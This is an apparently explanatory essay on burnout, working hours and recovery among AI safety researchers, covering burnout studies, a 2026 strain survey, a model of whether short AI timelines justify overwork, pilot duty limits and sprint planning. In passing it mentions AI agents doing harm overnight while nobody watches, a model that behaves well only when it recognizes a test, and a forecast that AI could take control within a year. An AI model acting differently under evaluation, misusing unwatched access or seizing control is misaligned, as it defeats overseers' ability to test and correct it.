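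Fortune (2026) reports that the Berkeley researchers recommend deliberate pauses to reconsider decisions and assumptions, and periods of uninterrupted focus. They have not yet tested whether this works. For a safety researcher, this could mean giving AI agents longer tasks and reading all their results at two fixed times a day. Some agents would sit idle for an hour or two, but that matters little if her attention is scarcer than the agents' time. The agents can also continue experiments overnight, unless they have enough access to do harm while nobody is watching.

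## Burnout, recovery and the strain reported in AI safety

Most people recover from one hard week, but someone who goes from deadline to deadline for a year may never fully recover between them. Someone who burns out may work less well for months or leave the field. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because researchers don't agree on who counts as burned out.

### Where burnout rates come from

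The World Health Organization (WHO) lists burnout in its International Classification of Diseases as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) attributes burnout's three dimensions (exhaustion, mental distance from one's job and reduced effectiveness) to chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed". The term applies only to work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO recognizes work burnout as occupational phenomenon, adds ICD-11 code*.

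Researchers usually measure burnout with a version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that gives a separate score for each dimension of burnout. The scores are a matter of degree, so the percentage of a profession reported as burned out depends on which score researchers choose as the cutoff.

One common method almost guarantees a high rate. *Burnout in the staff of a chronic care hospital* explains that Maslach and Jackson, who developed the questionnaire, proposed dividing a sample into three equal groups on each scale. A third of the people then have a "high" score for exhaustion, however tired or rested the whole sample is. If the three scales were unrelated, the share with a worrying score on at least one would be

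1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

and the share with a worrying score on all three would be (1/3)³, or about 4%. The scales are in fact related, which narrows the gap, but it can still be wide. Aronsson, Theorell and colleagues (2017), in *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms*, cite a Canadian study of 2,162 employees in which 11.8% were emotionally exhausted but only 3.9% met the criteria for burnout as a whole.

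Published burnout rates among radiologists range from 33% to 88%. *Incidence and factors associated with burnout in radiologists* found at least seven definitions of burnout among studies that all used some form of the same questionnaire. *Prevalence of burnout among GPs* found that stricter criteria produced lower rates for family doctors. Brisson (2025), in *On the vis inertiæ within burnout research*, discusses a review in which rates among orthopaedic surgeons ranged from 15% to 90%. He argues that any such rate is arbitrary, because researchers have no sound criteria for telling burned-out people from others.

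Brisson's objection is a good reason to ignore headlines about how many people are burned out. It applies less to studies that give people the same questionnaire twice to see whose scores got worse, because that comparison doesn't need a cut-off.

### Hours, workload, control and insecurity

Aronsson and his colleagues reviewed 25 studies that measured people's working conditions first and their burnout symptoms at least a year later, taking account of the symptoms they had at the start. *Holistic Assessment of Factors Associated with Exhaustion, the Main Symptom of Burnout* (Shoman, Rousson and colleagues, 2022) combined 65 studies that also followed people over time. *Occupational Risk Factors for Burnout Syndrome Among Healthcare Professionals* (Amiri, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) combined 109 studies, but some of these measured conditions and burnout at the same time.

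| Working condition | Odds ratio for later exhaustion (Aronsson and colleagues) | Correlation with later exhaustion (Shoman and colleagues) | Odds ratio for burnout in health workers (Amiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High workload | 4.22 | 0.38 | 1.97 |
| High demands | 2.53 | 0.33 | 3.14 |
| Low control | 1.63 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| Job insecurity | 1.39 | 0.16 | 1.34 |
| Long hours | too little evidence | – | 1.23 |

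Workload here means the amount of work, and demands mostly mean a rushed pace. An odds ratio of 1 means no link. If 10 in 100 people with an ordinary workload become exhausted, a ratio of 4.22 implies about 32 in 100 among those with a high workload. With the same starting rate, the ratio of 1.39 for insecurity implies about 13 in 100.

The three reviews give different figures, but in all of them having too much work or too little time matters more than control or insecurity. Low support from colleagues and managers also raises the risk of exhaustion (1.81 in Aronsson's review), and people who think their workplace is fair are much less likely to become exhausted (0.35). But Aronsson and colleagues rate the evidence as moderately strong only for control and support. They rate the evidence for workload as limited, so the figure of 4.22 could change a lot.

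Long hours have the weakest link with burnout. Aronsson's team found only one adequate study of long working weeks, with 523 people. The ratio of 1.23 comes from 39 studies, but Amiri and colleagues found signs that some small studies with weaker results were never published, so the true ratio may be lower.

Long hours may still be harmful. *Burnout, psychological wellbeing, and musculoskeletal complaints in UK GPs* reports no association between burnout and the length of the working day, but doctors who worked more than nine hours a day had an average burnout score of 2.43, compared with 2.26 for the others. The difference (d of about 0.2) narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Very long weeks may be worse. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* describes a study that followed 2,960 workers for five years. Compared with those who worked 35 to 40 hours a week,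 those who worked more than 55 had 1.66 times the risk of developing depressive symptoms and 1.74 times the risk of anxiety symptoms.

Hours and workload are also hard to separate, because people often work long hours when they have too much to do. The difference matters most when a manager tries to help. Shortening hours without cutting tasks only makes the day more rushed, as with the doctors' shifts. If the manager drops some tasks, people's hours will probably fall without a rule limiting them.

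Burnout can also make work feel more stressful. In *Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout*, Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle combined 48 studies with 26,319 people and found that stressful conditions increased later burnout only slightly, while burnout had a larger effect on the stress people later reported. Exhausted people may fall behind on their tasks or find the same tasks harder than before. This probably explains some of the link between workload and exhaustion in Shoman's review, because simple correlations don't account for how exhausted people already were.

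The studies may also miss some of the harm. Shoman and colleagues point out that the people who suffer most may quit, and researchers who follow a company's employees then lose track of them.

If burnout and stress feed each other, it makes sense to act early. Dormann and Guthier told idw, a German science news service, that companies should start with how managers behave, for example by letting employees give feedback about stress at any time. They said proper recovery could also help. Their analysis did not test these suggestions.

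### Burnout and performance

Burned-out people do somewhat worse at their jobs. *The link between burnout and job performance* (2023), a meta-analysis of 45 studies, found that performance correlated at −0.17 with exhaustion, −0.16 with mental distance and −0.23 with feeling ineffective. A correlation of −0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35 between two groups of equal size, close to the average benefit of a break in the incubation experiments. Feeling ineffective was more strongly linked to performance in corporate roles (−0.41) than in customer-facing jobs (−0.23).

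An earlier meta-analysis by Swider and Zimmerman, which Aronsson and his colleagues cite, found that the three dimensions of burnout together had a correlation of 0.36 with performance and 0.33 with people leaving their jobs. The link with leaving may matter more for a small safety team. A researcher who does slightly worse work for a few months can recover, but one who leaves takes her knowledge of a problem that perhaps only a few people understand.

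The correlations don't show whether exhaustion made people perform badly or bad results wore them down. A researcher who has been stuck for a year may feel ineffective because she has produced little. The correlations also show little about difficult thinking. *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* mentions only one study that compared objective tests of thinking with performance at work. We don't know whether burnout makes people worse at finding a new way to frame a problem.

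### Doctoral students in Swedish medical records

Doctoral students are probably the closest large group to conceptual researchers in AI safety. They spend years on problems they may not solve, usually on temporary contracts. Satinsky and colleagues combined 16 surveys with more than 23,000 doctoral students and found symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%. But students with symptoms may be more likely to answer a survey about mental health, and people who were already unwell may be more likely to start a doctorate.

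Swedish medical records avoid both problems, because they cover everyone and include the years before students began their PhDs. Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health*, used these records to follow 20,085 people who started doctorates between 2006 and 2017. They compared the students with people of the same age and sex who had a master's degree in the same field but no doctorate.

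Before the doctorate, the two groups collected prescriptions for psychiatric medication at similar rates. Once they started, the students' use rose every year until the fifth, when it was about 40% higher than in the year before the doctorate, a figure also in the published version (Bergvall et al., 2025). It then fell as most of them finished. Use rose in nearly every field except medicine and health.

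The 40% rise is 2.5 percentage points, or one extra student in 40. The researchers compared it with the sudden death of a parent, after which the use of such medication rose by 28% and returned to normal by the second year. They conclude that a doctorate has a larger relative effect that lasts longer. But the death of a parent added 3 percentage points, slightly more than the doctorate, because more of the people in that comparison used medication to begin with.

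Bergvall and her colleagues also tested other explanations. Students' use of other kinds of medicine rose much less, and their hospital admissions for mental disorders rose too, which suggests that they had not simply become more willing to see a doctor. People who finished a master's degree and did not go on to a doctorate showed no such effect, so leaving university life was not the cause.

*PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from Swedish records, that surveys had exaggerated a real problem. In a given year, about 7% of doctoral students received medication or a diagnosis for depression and about 5% for anxiety, less than a third of the survey estimates. After the researchers adjusted for differences in method, the rates were 43% of the survey figure for depression and 72% for anxiety. Yet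 the students fared worse than comparable people, and the whole difference arose during the doctorate.

It is less clear from the records which part of a doctorate causes the harm. Students employed by a company were 28% less likely to start medication than those employed by a university. Bergvall and colleagues suggest that worry about an academic career may explain the difference, but companies choose whom they employ and may offer better supervision or clearer projects.

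### Evenings and holidays

Psychologists call it detachment when people stop thinking about work during their time off. Sabine Sonnentag and others have studied it for two decades, often using diaries, and find that people who detach more in the evening tend to be less exhausted and sleep better. Causation partly runs the other way too, since people with too much work find it harder to detach.

Mark Cropley and his colleagues distinguish tense, upsetting thoughts about work from calm thinking about how to solve a problem, and they find that the upsetting thoughts are more closely linked with fatigue. An evening spent worrying whether a proof matters may do a lot of harm. Having an idea about the proof while cooking or walking probably does little, so researchers may not have to give up such ideas in order to recover.

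Holidays also help, at least for a while. In a study published in 1997, Mina Westman and Dov Eden asked 76 office workers to rate their burnout before, during and after a holiday. Burnout fell during the holiday but was back at its old level three weeks after they returned. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Ryan Grant, Beth Buchanan and Kristen Shockley concluded that holidays improve well-being more than earlier reviewers thought and that the benefit fades more slowly. They also concluded that people gain most when they detach from work while away.

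If the benefit of a holiday lasts for a fixed time after people return to work, several short holidays are better than one long one. If people feel better during a holiday and for three weeks afterwards, one four-week holiday gives seven better weeks, and four one-week holidays give sixteen. A week may not restore people as fully as a month, especially if they are already burned out, so this may overstate the advantage. Neither schedule changes the workload they return to.

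### Wellbeing programmes and changes to the work

An employer can try to help people cope better or can change the work that wears them out. In a 2024 study by William Fleming, based on a survey of 46,336 British employees, those who had taken part in programmes such as resilience training, mindfulness and wellbeing apps were no better off than colleagues who had not. This is weak evidence that the programmes fail, because people who already feel bad may be more likely to sign up.

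In 2017 Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 19 controlled studies of programmes to reduce burnout among doctors. Programmes aimed at individuals reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations on average. Changes to the organisation, such as new schedules or a lighter workload, reduced it by 0.45. Different hospitals tried the two approaches, so the comparison between them is less reliable than either result. But the larger effect of organisational changes fits the evidence that workload and pace are among the main causes of burnout.

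For an AI safety team, this suggests dropping tasks and giving people more say over their work before paying for a meditation app. Individual help can still be useful, particularly for someone with an anxiety disorder or depression, which a lighter schedule may not cure.

Ordinary therapy may need adjusting for people who work on catastrophic risks. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Therapists often ask anxious clients to consider the evidence for and against a frightening belief. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has usually done that already and still believes it, so the exercise may only convince her that the therapist hasn't understood.

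### The 2026 survey

The most often quoted figures on strain in AI safety come from a survey by Greenberg's team. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him in June 2026, also spoke to therapists who treat people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

| Reported problem | Share of respondents |
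|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about their work | 54% |

The median respondent chose six problems from the list. 52% said their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

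These figures combine AI safety with other fields. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on an internet forum for people who worked, or had worked, on existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health or similar problems. Nobody has published separate results for those in AI safety.

With about 80 respondents, chance alone gives the burnout figure a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. Self-selection could matter more. The invitation announced that the survey was about psychological challenges, which people with such challenges may find more interesting. If 40% of those who saw it had experienced burnout, and they were twice as likely to respond as the others, the share among respondents would be

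(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

which is almost the figure the survey found. The question was also much looser than the Maslach questionnaire. Greenberg describes burnout as something that can mean a loss of motivation or feeling too stressed to function, so nobody should compare the 59% with rates for doctors or radiologists. The survey is fair evidence that many people in these fields are under strain, but we can't use it to say how many.

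An estimate has since circulated that mental health problems reduce the AI safety field's output by 6–7%. This is a guess by an AI model, Claude Fable 5, which someone in the field asked for a rough calculation, and it came with a range of about 3% to 13%. If the 52% who reported at least moderate harm are representative of the field, a 6.5% loss would mean that each of them lost an eighth of their output, or five hours of a 40-hour week. But nobody knows how much output people lose when they report "moderate" harm. If it is 5%, the field loses less than 3%, and if it is 30%, the field loses about 16%.

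Even a correct figure would not show how much output a team could recover. Some of the anxiety comes from the belief that the work is urgent and important, which also motivates people to work hard or change careers. A programme that made them calmer by making the work seem less important might not raise output.

### Moral stakes or insecure careers

People in AI safety disagree about why the work is a strain, but many think the stakes are the main cause. If someone believes her research could help prevent a catastrophe, she can always find a reason to work another hour and may feel guilty when she doesn't. The therapists Rodriguez spoke to described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, with compulsive checking of the news. Greenberg adds that people may compete for admiration by working the hardest, which has more to do with status than with preventing a catastrophe.

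The way people live may make this worse. In the San Francisco Bay Area especially, someone can work with AI safety researchers, share a house with them and meet more of them at parties, so conversations about AI risk may continue long after work ends. A manager of a training programme in the field thinks burnout can be common even among people who don't work the longest hours, and this social overlap would help explain that. The manager's view is only one person's impression, but it agrees with the weak link between hours and burnout in the larger studies.

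Sceptics reply that the figures resemble those from academia, where few people think the fate of the world depends on their work. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work, compared with the 45% in Greenberg's survey who had considered leaving or cutting back. The sceptics also suspect that people in AI safety attribute the strain to the importance of their work because that explanation is flattering. In the sceptics' view, long hours, perfectionism and competition for a few good jobs would be enough to explain it.

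Defenders of the first view answer that academia is a poor comparison because young academics have low pay and little job security, while AI safety is well funded. If people in AI safety are under as much strain as postdocs, they argue, something other than pay and job security must be contributing to it.

That answer depends on who counts as working in AI safety. A permanent employee of a large AI company may be secure and well paid, but many people enter the field through fellowships of about three months, then apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. Fellowship organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026, while a 2025 estimate put the full-time staff of AI safety organisations at about 1,100. The first figure counts places over a whole year, so the two are not directly comparable. If each place lasts twelve weeks, there would be roughly 460 to 580 fellows at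 any one time. That would be a large minority of the field, even if the staff estimate is too low.

The Swedish records support the sceptics to some extent, since they show that doctoral study can harm mental health even when the work has nothing to do with threats to humanity. But job insecurity had one of the weakest links with exhaustion in all three reviews, which makes it doubtful that short contracts are the main cause. Most people in those studies had ordinary jobs, though, and having to reapply every three months may be much more stressful than a vague fear of redundancy.

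Similar survey figures can't settle the question, because different causes can produce the same amount of strain. It would be more useful to compare safety researchers with other machine learning researchers at the same company, who have similar pay, contracts and deadlines but may feel less responsible for preventing a catastrophe. Studies could also compare people on short AI safety fellowships with permanent staff who do the same work.

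What employers and funders should do depends on the cause of the strain. If short contracts cause much of it, funders could offer two-year grants instead of three-month ones. If it comes mostly from never getting away from the subject, longer grants will help less. Limiting office hours will also do less for someone whose housemates all work on AI. She may gain more from joining a football team or seeing old friends who prefer to talk about other things.

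## Whether short AI timelines justify overwork

A researcher can know that long weeks may burn her out and still choose them because she thinks only the next year or two will matter. If AI systems take over most AI research in 2027, the work she could have done in 2030 may be worth very little.

Recent forecasts have strengthened this argument. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

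### The case for long weeks

If the decisive period is near, few new people will have time to join the field, so each person already in it matters more. Work for a fast scenario is also more urgent than work that pays off only in a slower one. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, questions whether short timelines deserve priority in general, but says that researchers who can start useful work immediately should plausibly focus on them. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes Josh Batson of Anthropic describing his field as trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years".

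A commenter on Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that a high level of burnout might be optimal, while stressing uncertainty. The comment was a reply to Salamon's statement that she saw more burnout than was probably best for reducing AI risk. The commenter argued that some people are worth hiring if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying the 60-hour job, even if she then burned out and left alignment work permanently. This would be especially likely if many more people will want to do the work later, because her own later years would then matter less.

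This is stronger than the usual argument that more hours produce more output, because it compares the long week with not getting the job.

### Salamon's reply

Salamon argues that the right response to an emergency depends on how long it lasts and how well people know what would help. Skipping sleep may make sense for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but someone with a year should go to bed. A person who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, and may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job to get it. Salamon thinks nobody has such exact knowledge of how to make AI safe. Broad knowledge, friendships and the energy to take an interest in something new may therefore prove more useful than whatever people gain by giving them up.

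In the comments, Salamon agreed that people working 60 hours a week would probably produce more than the same people working 35 if everything depended on one engineering project and each person's contribution mattered for only a year or two. But she didn't think this described AI safety. Someone who is only just good enough to be hired adds only the difference between themselves and the next candidate, and they could do something useful elsewhere. People new to the field could also expect to be more productive in two years. Salamon had once made a similar mistake about her own future. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or ten years because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she still didn't think she was negligible.

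Her point about time is weaker now than in 2022, when she thought powerful AI was probably more than five years away, but her point about maps is as strong as before, since people don't learn which research would help just because they have less time to do it.

### A model of output and leaving

A simple model can estimate how short the remaining time must be for overwork to pay. Suppose a researcher produces r units of work a year, where one unit is what she would produce in a year of ordinary weeks. She leaves the field at a yearly rate λ, so the chance that she is still working after t years is e^(−λt). If we add up r × e^(−λt) from now until T years ahead, when further work stops mattering, we get

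expected output = r(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

The values of r and λ in this table are invented.

| | 45-hour week | 60-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate r | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Yearly rate of leaving λ | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Chance of still working after five years | 67% | 29% |
| Expected output over one year | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Expected output over five years | 4.12 | 3.28 |

The longer week produces 6% more over one year and 20% less over five. The two are equal at about 1.7 years.

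That break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. The next table changes the values for the 60-hour week and keeps those for the 45-hour week the same.

| Output rate r | Yearly rate of leaving λ | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.6 years |
| 1.15 | 0.25 | 1.7 years |
| 1.24 | 0.25 | 2.7 years |
| 1.33 | 0.25 | 3.8 years |
| 1.15 | 0.15 | 4.4 years |

An r of 1.33 means output rises in full proportion to hours. The curve for munition workers implies about 1.24, so 1.15 may be too low for countable work such as checking transcripts. For conceptual research, r could be below 1, in which case the long week would produce less than the shorter one over any period.

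The leaving rates are even less certain, because nobody has compared how often safety researchers leave after working 45 and 60 hours a week. Long hours were only weakly linked to burnout in the large reviews, so the invented gap between the two rates may be too wide. If long hours drive fewer people out of the field than assumed, long weeks are more attractive than the first table suggests.

### When nobody knows the date

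The model assumes that the researcher knows T. Suppose instead that the decisive moment may come at any time, with a constant yearly rate h, so that the average wait is 1/h years. Expected output is then r/(λ + h). With the original values, the 60-hour week produces more only if the average wait is below about 0.95 years, compared with 1.7 years for a known date. Even at that average, there is about a one-in-six chance that the wait lasts longer than 1.7 years, and a researcher who has burned out may then miss a lot of useful time.

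The commenter's point that later labour is worth less fits the same formula, because a yearly fall in the value of work has the same effect as a higher h. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, from which many people have entered AI safety, at 10–25% a year. If AI safety grows by 25% a year and each person's work loses value in proportion, the break-even average wait rises from 0.95 years to about 1.2, which strengthens the case for overwork only slightly.

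Forecasters disagree about the date by decades. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, thinks AI systems could plausibly take control within 6 to 12 months, although he stresses the uncertainty. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and successful forecasters. LEAP asked when AI would outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate.

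Recent forecasting errors favour shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI progressed faster over 18 months than most forecasters had expected. Lifland and colleagues also expected slower progress. Less than three months before their November update, they gave under 4% probability, even in their most aggressive forecast, to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. But forecasts that change this much in three months are a poor basis for an irreversible decision, such as working to the point of burnout. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, also warns that in 2028 powerful AI may still seem to be just around the corner.

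Suppose a researcher works 60-hour weeks for one year, then returns to 45 hours if her work still matters. Compared with working 45 hours throughout, she gains 0.06 units if her work stops mattering after that year. If it matters for ten years in total, she loses 0.87 units on average, because she is more likely to have left by the end of the first year. She would need to be about 94% sure of the one-year scenario for the longer hours to be worthwhile, or about 76% sure if output rose in full proportion to hours.

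Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Assuming human safety work stops mattering at that point, overwork isn't worth the risk on these numbers, even under their forecast. A defender of overwork could answer that a unit of work is worth more in the fast scenario, but at even odds it would have to be worth about fifteen times as much as in the slower one to justify overwork.

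### Returning, replacing and training

The model treats leaving as permanent, which is too pessimistic, and its results depend on recovery as much as on any other assumption. If people who burn out return after a year on average, someone on the 60-hour schedule is working rather than recovering about 80% of the time in the long run. She produces 0.92 units a year, almost the same as the 0.93 of someone on the 45-hour schedule. If people return after six months, the 60-hour schedule produces more, 1.02 units a year compared with 0.96.

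The same calculation applies to an employer who replaces people. If a trained successor takes over after six months, the employer gets more work out of the 60-hour schedule, whatever happens to the person who left. But colleagues have to interrupt their own work to train the successor, and Forethought points out that short timelines leave little time to train new researchers. An employer who expects the decisive year to be 2027 therefore can't count on replacing people easily.

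Experience has a smaller effect. If a researcher's work becomes 10% more valuable each year, the break-even average wait falls from 0.95 to 0.87 years.

In the model, she also works at full strength until she leaves, but burned-out people tend to perform somewhat worse while still in the job. Early help could prevent some of this loss even when time is short. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) describes delaying an account of neglected mental health by about six months because timelines seemed short. The writer now thinks people can improve their lives fairly quickly and wishes such an account had been available a year earlier. This is one person's experience, but a problem that takes two months to treat is worth treating even if only a year remains.

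### More work in the wrong direction

r measures how much someone produces, but not whether that work helps. The main objection to overwork in *a simple argument for trying less hard*, a forum post from June 2026, is that people who try to improve the long-term future can't be sure they are doing more good than harm. For example, research meant to make AI safer can also speed up AI development. The post argues that the harder people pursue a goal, the more they distort the evidence to justify it, and the less time they have to reconsider.

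A small loss of judgement could cancel a large gain in output. Suppose 60% of a team's work helps and the other 40% does as much harm per unit of work as the rest does good, so the net benefit is 20% of output. If long weeks reduce the helpful share to 58%, the net benefit falls to 16% of output. Even if the team produces 15% more, its net benefit is then 1.15 × 16% ≈ 18% of the original output, down from 20%.

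The post gives no evidence that long hours have this effect, and its author doesn't claim to know how much less people should work. One reader replied that stopping to reconsider can itself be a way of trying hard. Nathan Lambert, who trains openly available language models, reports a similar effect on his own work in Interconnects' *Burning out*, where he says overwork makes his approaches narrower and less creative and makes him worse at spotting technical dead ends. This would matter more to someone choosing the team's experiments than to someone running a planned series of them.

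People who believe in short timelines may also gain more by changing what they work on than by working longer hours. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence perhaps around early 2028. He argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and urges them to switch to work that could bring about a pause or a much slower pace. If half of someone's projects can't pay off in time, replacing them with equally good projects that can would double her useful output in the same hours. A pause or slowdown would also lengthen the period in which the field needs experienced people.

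### Colleagues and the person herself

A researcher who works long hours can make her colleagues think they have to as well. If she answers messages at midnight, others may start to do the same, including people for whom long hours are much harder. A team that expects 60 hours a week also loses candidates who have small children or know they can't sustain those hours. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter who works about 60 hours a week and considers 70 reasonable would still bet that a culture of very long hours reduces productivity, unless the organisation takes special care to hire people who suit it.

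The formula also leaves out the researcher's own life. Overwork takes time from her family and may make her ill, and these losses matter even if her output never falls. Salamon worries particularly about people who set aside hopes of a relationship or children because they think AI risk requires it. An adult who understands what she might lose may choose to accept that risk for a cause she believes in, but it is quite different for an employer to make it a condition of the job, especially for someone on a three-month fellowship who needs a good reference.

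### Why a sprint is different

In the model, overtime may make a researcher leave before she has done her later work. The less time remains, the less work she would lose by leaving. If she knew that exactly five years remained, her best plan under the original values would be to work ordinary weeks until about ten months before the end, then 60-hour weeks. Even then, she would produce 4.16 units, only 1% more than the 4.12 from ordinary weeks throughout.

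The model also assumes that the risk of someone leaving jumps in the first long week and disappears as soon as ordinary hours return. But a few hard weeks followed by real recovery probably add much less risk than the same weeks in the middle of a hard year. When long weeks have no end date, people don't get that recovery, and they can't postpone a medical appointment or a talk with a partner for years as they might for a month.

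However, a short sprint adds little work. Six weeks at 1.15 times the normal rate produce 6.9 normal weeks of work. If the researcher then takes a week off, she has done that work in seven weeks, slightly less than at her usual pace. The sprint mainly gets work done earlier, which is worthwhile if a result is much more valuable before a release decision than after it. If one urgent deadline follows another, there is no quieter period in which to take that week off.

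## Planning ordinary weeks, sprints and emergencies in a safety team

A team planning its next few months can't wait for better experiments, so it needs rules that fit the current evidence and that it can change later. We call a rule well supported if controlled studies agree and the people in them did something close to the team's own work. A rule is plausible if its evidence comes from puzzles, other jobs or correlations. It is a matter of judgement if nobody has tested it, or if it depends mainly on what the team values. Few rules are well supported, because most of the studies were of students, factory workers and office staff.

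### Ordinary weeks

| Rule | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone room for about eight hours in bed, above all before monitoring or checking | Well supported | Short nights cause lapses that people may not notice in themselves |
| Work on a hard problem for a long, uninterrupted stretch before taking a break from it | Plausible | Breaks helped more after longer preparation, and getting started takes time |
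| Keep a second problem ready for when the first one stalls | Plausible | Switching helped in experiments, but on short puzzles |
| Leave a hard problem in the late afternoon and return to it in the morning | Plausible | The night takes no working time, so even a small benefit is worth having |
| Keep evenings and at least one full day a week free of messages | Plausible | People who stop thinking about work recover better, partly because they have less of it |
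| Drop tasks before changing anyone's hours | Plausible | Workload has a closer link with exhaustion than hours do |
| Set the normal week at 40 to 45 hours | Judgement | No study gives the best number for conceptual research |

The rule about long stretches mostly affects when meetings are scheduled. Suppose a researcher works from nine to five with an hour for lunch at noon, and needs an hour to get into her problem at the start of the day and after any interruption. A meeting from ten to eleven leaves her three useful hours, all in the afternoon. If the meeting moves to four o'clock, she has two useful hours before lunch and two after it, so she gains an hour without working longer.

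Knowing when to turn to the second problem is harder, because a researcher may be stuck for a while before she notices. She can write down her next step at the end of each day. If she has written much the same step three days in a row, she should switch for a day or two, though the choice of three days is a guess. The note also helps her pick up the problem again later. The second problem should be real work, preferably of a different kind.

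A manager can't supervise anyone's sleep, but she can avoid scheduling work that cuts into it. Someone who takes a call with colleagues abroad at eleven at night shouldn't have a meeting at eight the next morning. People should also be able to say, without explaining why, that they are too tired to monitor a system that day.

### Limits on airline pilots

Airline pilots can do great harm if they miss something while tired, and American law limits how long they may work. The current limits, Part 117, took effect in January 2014. The Air Line Pilots Association's *Guide to Part 117 Flight-Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2019) calls them science based and the first major revision in 60 years. The association is a union with its own reasons to favour limits, and no experiment could show that the right number is 60 hours rather than 55. For a safety team, how the limits fit together is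 more useful than the exact numbers.

| Period | Limit for one pilot |
|---|---|
| One duty period that starts between midnight and 3:59 a.m. | 9 hours on duty |
| Any 168 hours (7 days) | 60 hours on duty |
| Any 672 hours (28 days) | 190 hours on duty and 100 hours flying |
| Any 365 days | 1,000 hours flying |

*§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* sets the limits on flying, and *Table B to Part 117* sets the limit for night starts. Both are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The weekly and four-weekly limits on duty, which includes preparation and waiting as well as flying, appear just before *§ 117.25 Rest period* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

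A pilot may work 60 hours in one week but no more than 190 over four weeks, an average of 47.5 a week. A safety team that adopted the same limits could still run a sprint, but two 60-hour weeks would leave each person only 70 hours for the other two. People would then get shorter weeks to offset the long ones without having to ask for time off. This approach is plausible because lost sleep and missed recovery seem to do more harm as they build up. Both limits are a matter of judgement, and the 60-hour ceiling is meant for rare weeks.

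Flying, the part of a pilot's job where a lapse is most dangerous, has its own limit of a little over half the hours on duty. A safety team could similarly limit how long anyone watches a live system without limiting how long they read or write.

The law is also strict about what counts as rest. During a required rest period, an airline may not assign a pilot any duty or keep her on standby. The Code of Federal Regulations requires that she get at least 30 consecutive hours free from all duty in the 168 hours before she starts work. By this standard, Sunday doesn't count as a day off for a researcher who has to answer messages.

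Even these limits have exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* lists separate sections on extending a duty period and on emergencies. A team that sets limits should likewise decide in advance who may allow someone to exceed them, because the person asking during a crisis may be tired.

### Sprints

A sprint suits work whose steps people can list beforehand, such as a planned series of experiments, a model evaluation, or a report on results the team already has. In work whose output can be counted, extra hours add output for a while, though each adds less than the last. The same is plausibly true of these tasks.

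Looking for a new framing probably doesn't suit a sprint. Nobody can say whether two weeks will be enough, and time pressure seems to discourage people from looking beyond the ideas they already have. A manager can check whether work suits a sprint by asking for a list of the remaining tasks and the hours each one needs. If the main task is "work out what we mean by honesty", it doesn't belong in a sprint. The researcher doing it may still benefit if the team cancels its meetings for two weeks, because she would have more uninterrupted time without working longer days.

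Some tasks turn into framing problems halfway through. Testers might discover that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, in which case running the remaining tests faster won't help. A sensible response is to let one or two people leave the sprint to rethink the tests while the others finish the parts that are still valid.

Before anyone works longer hours, the manager should cut the team's other duties. This plausibly helps, because people under time pressure were more creative when they could concentrate on one thing. People should still sleep as much as they do in an ordinary week, and the evidence for this is as strong for evaluations as for any other careful checking. They can therefore stay until eight in the evening, but not until one in the morning.

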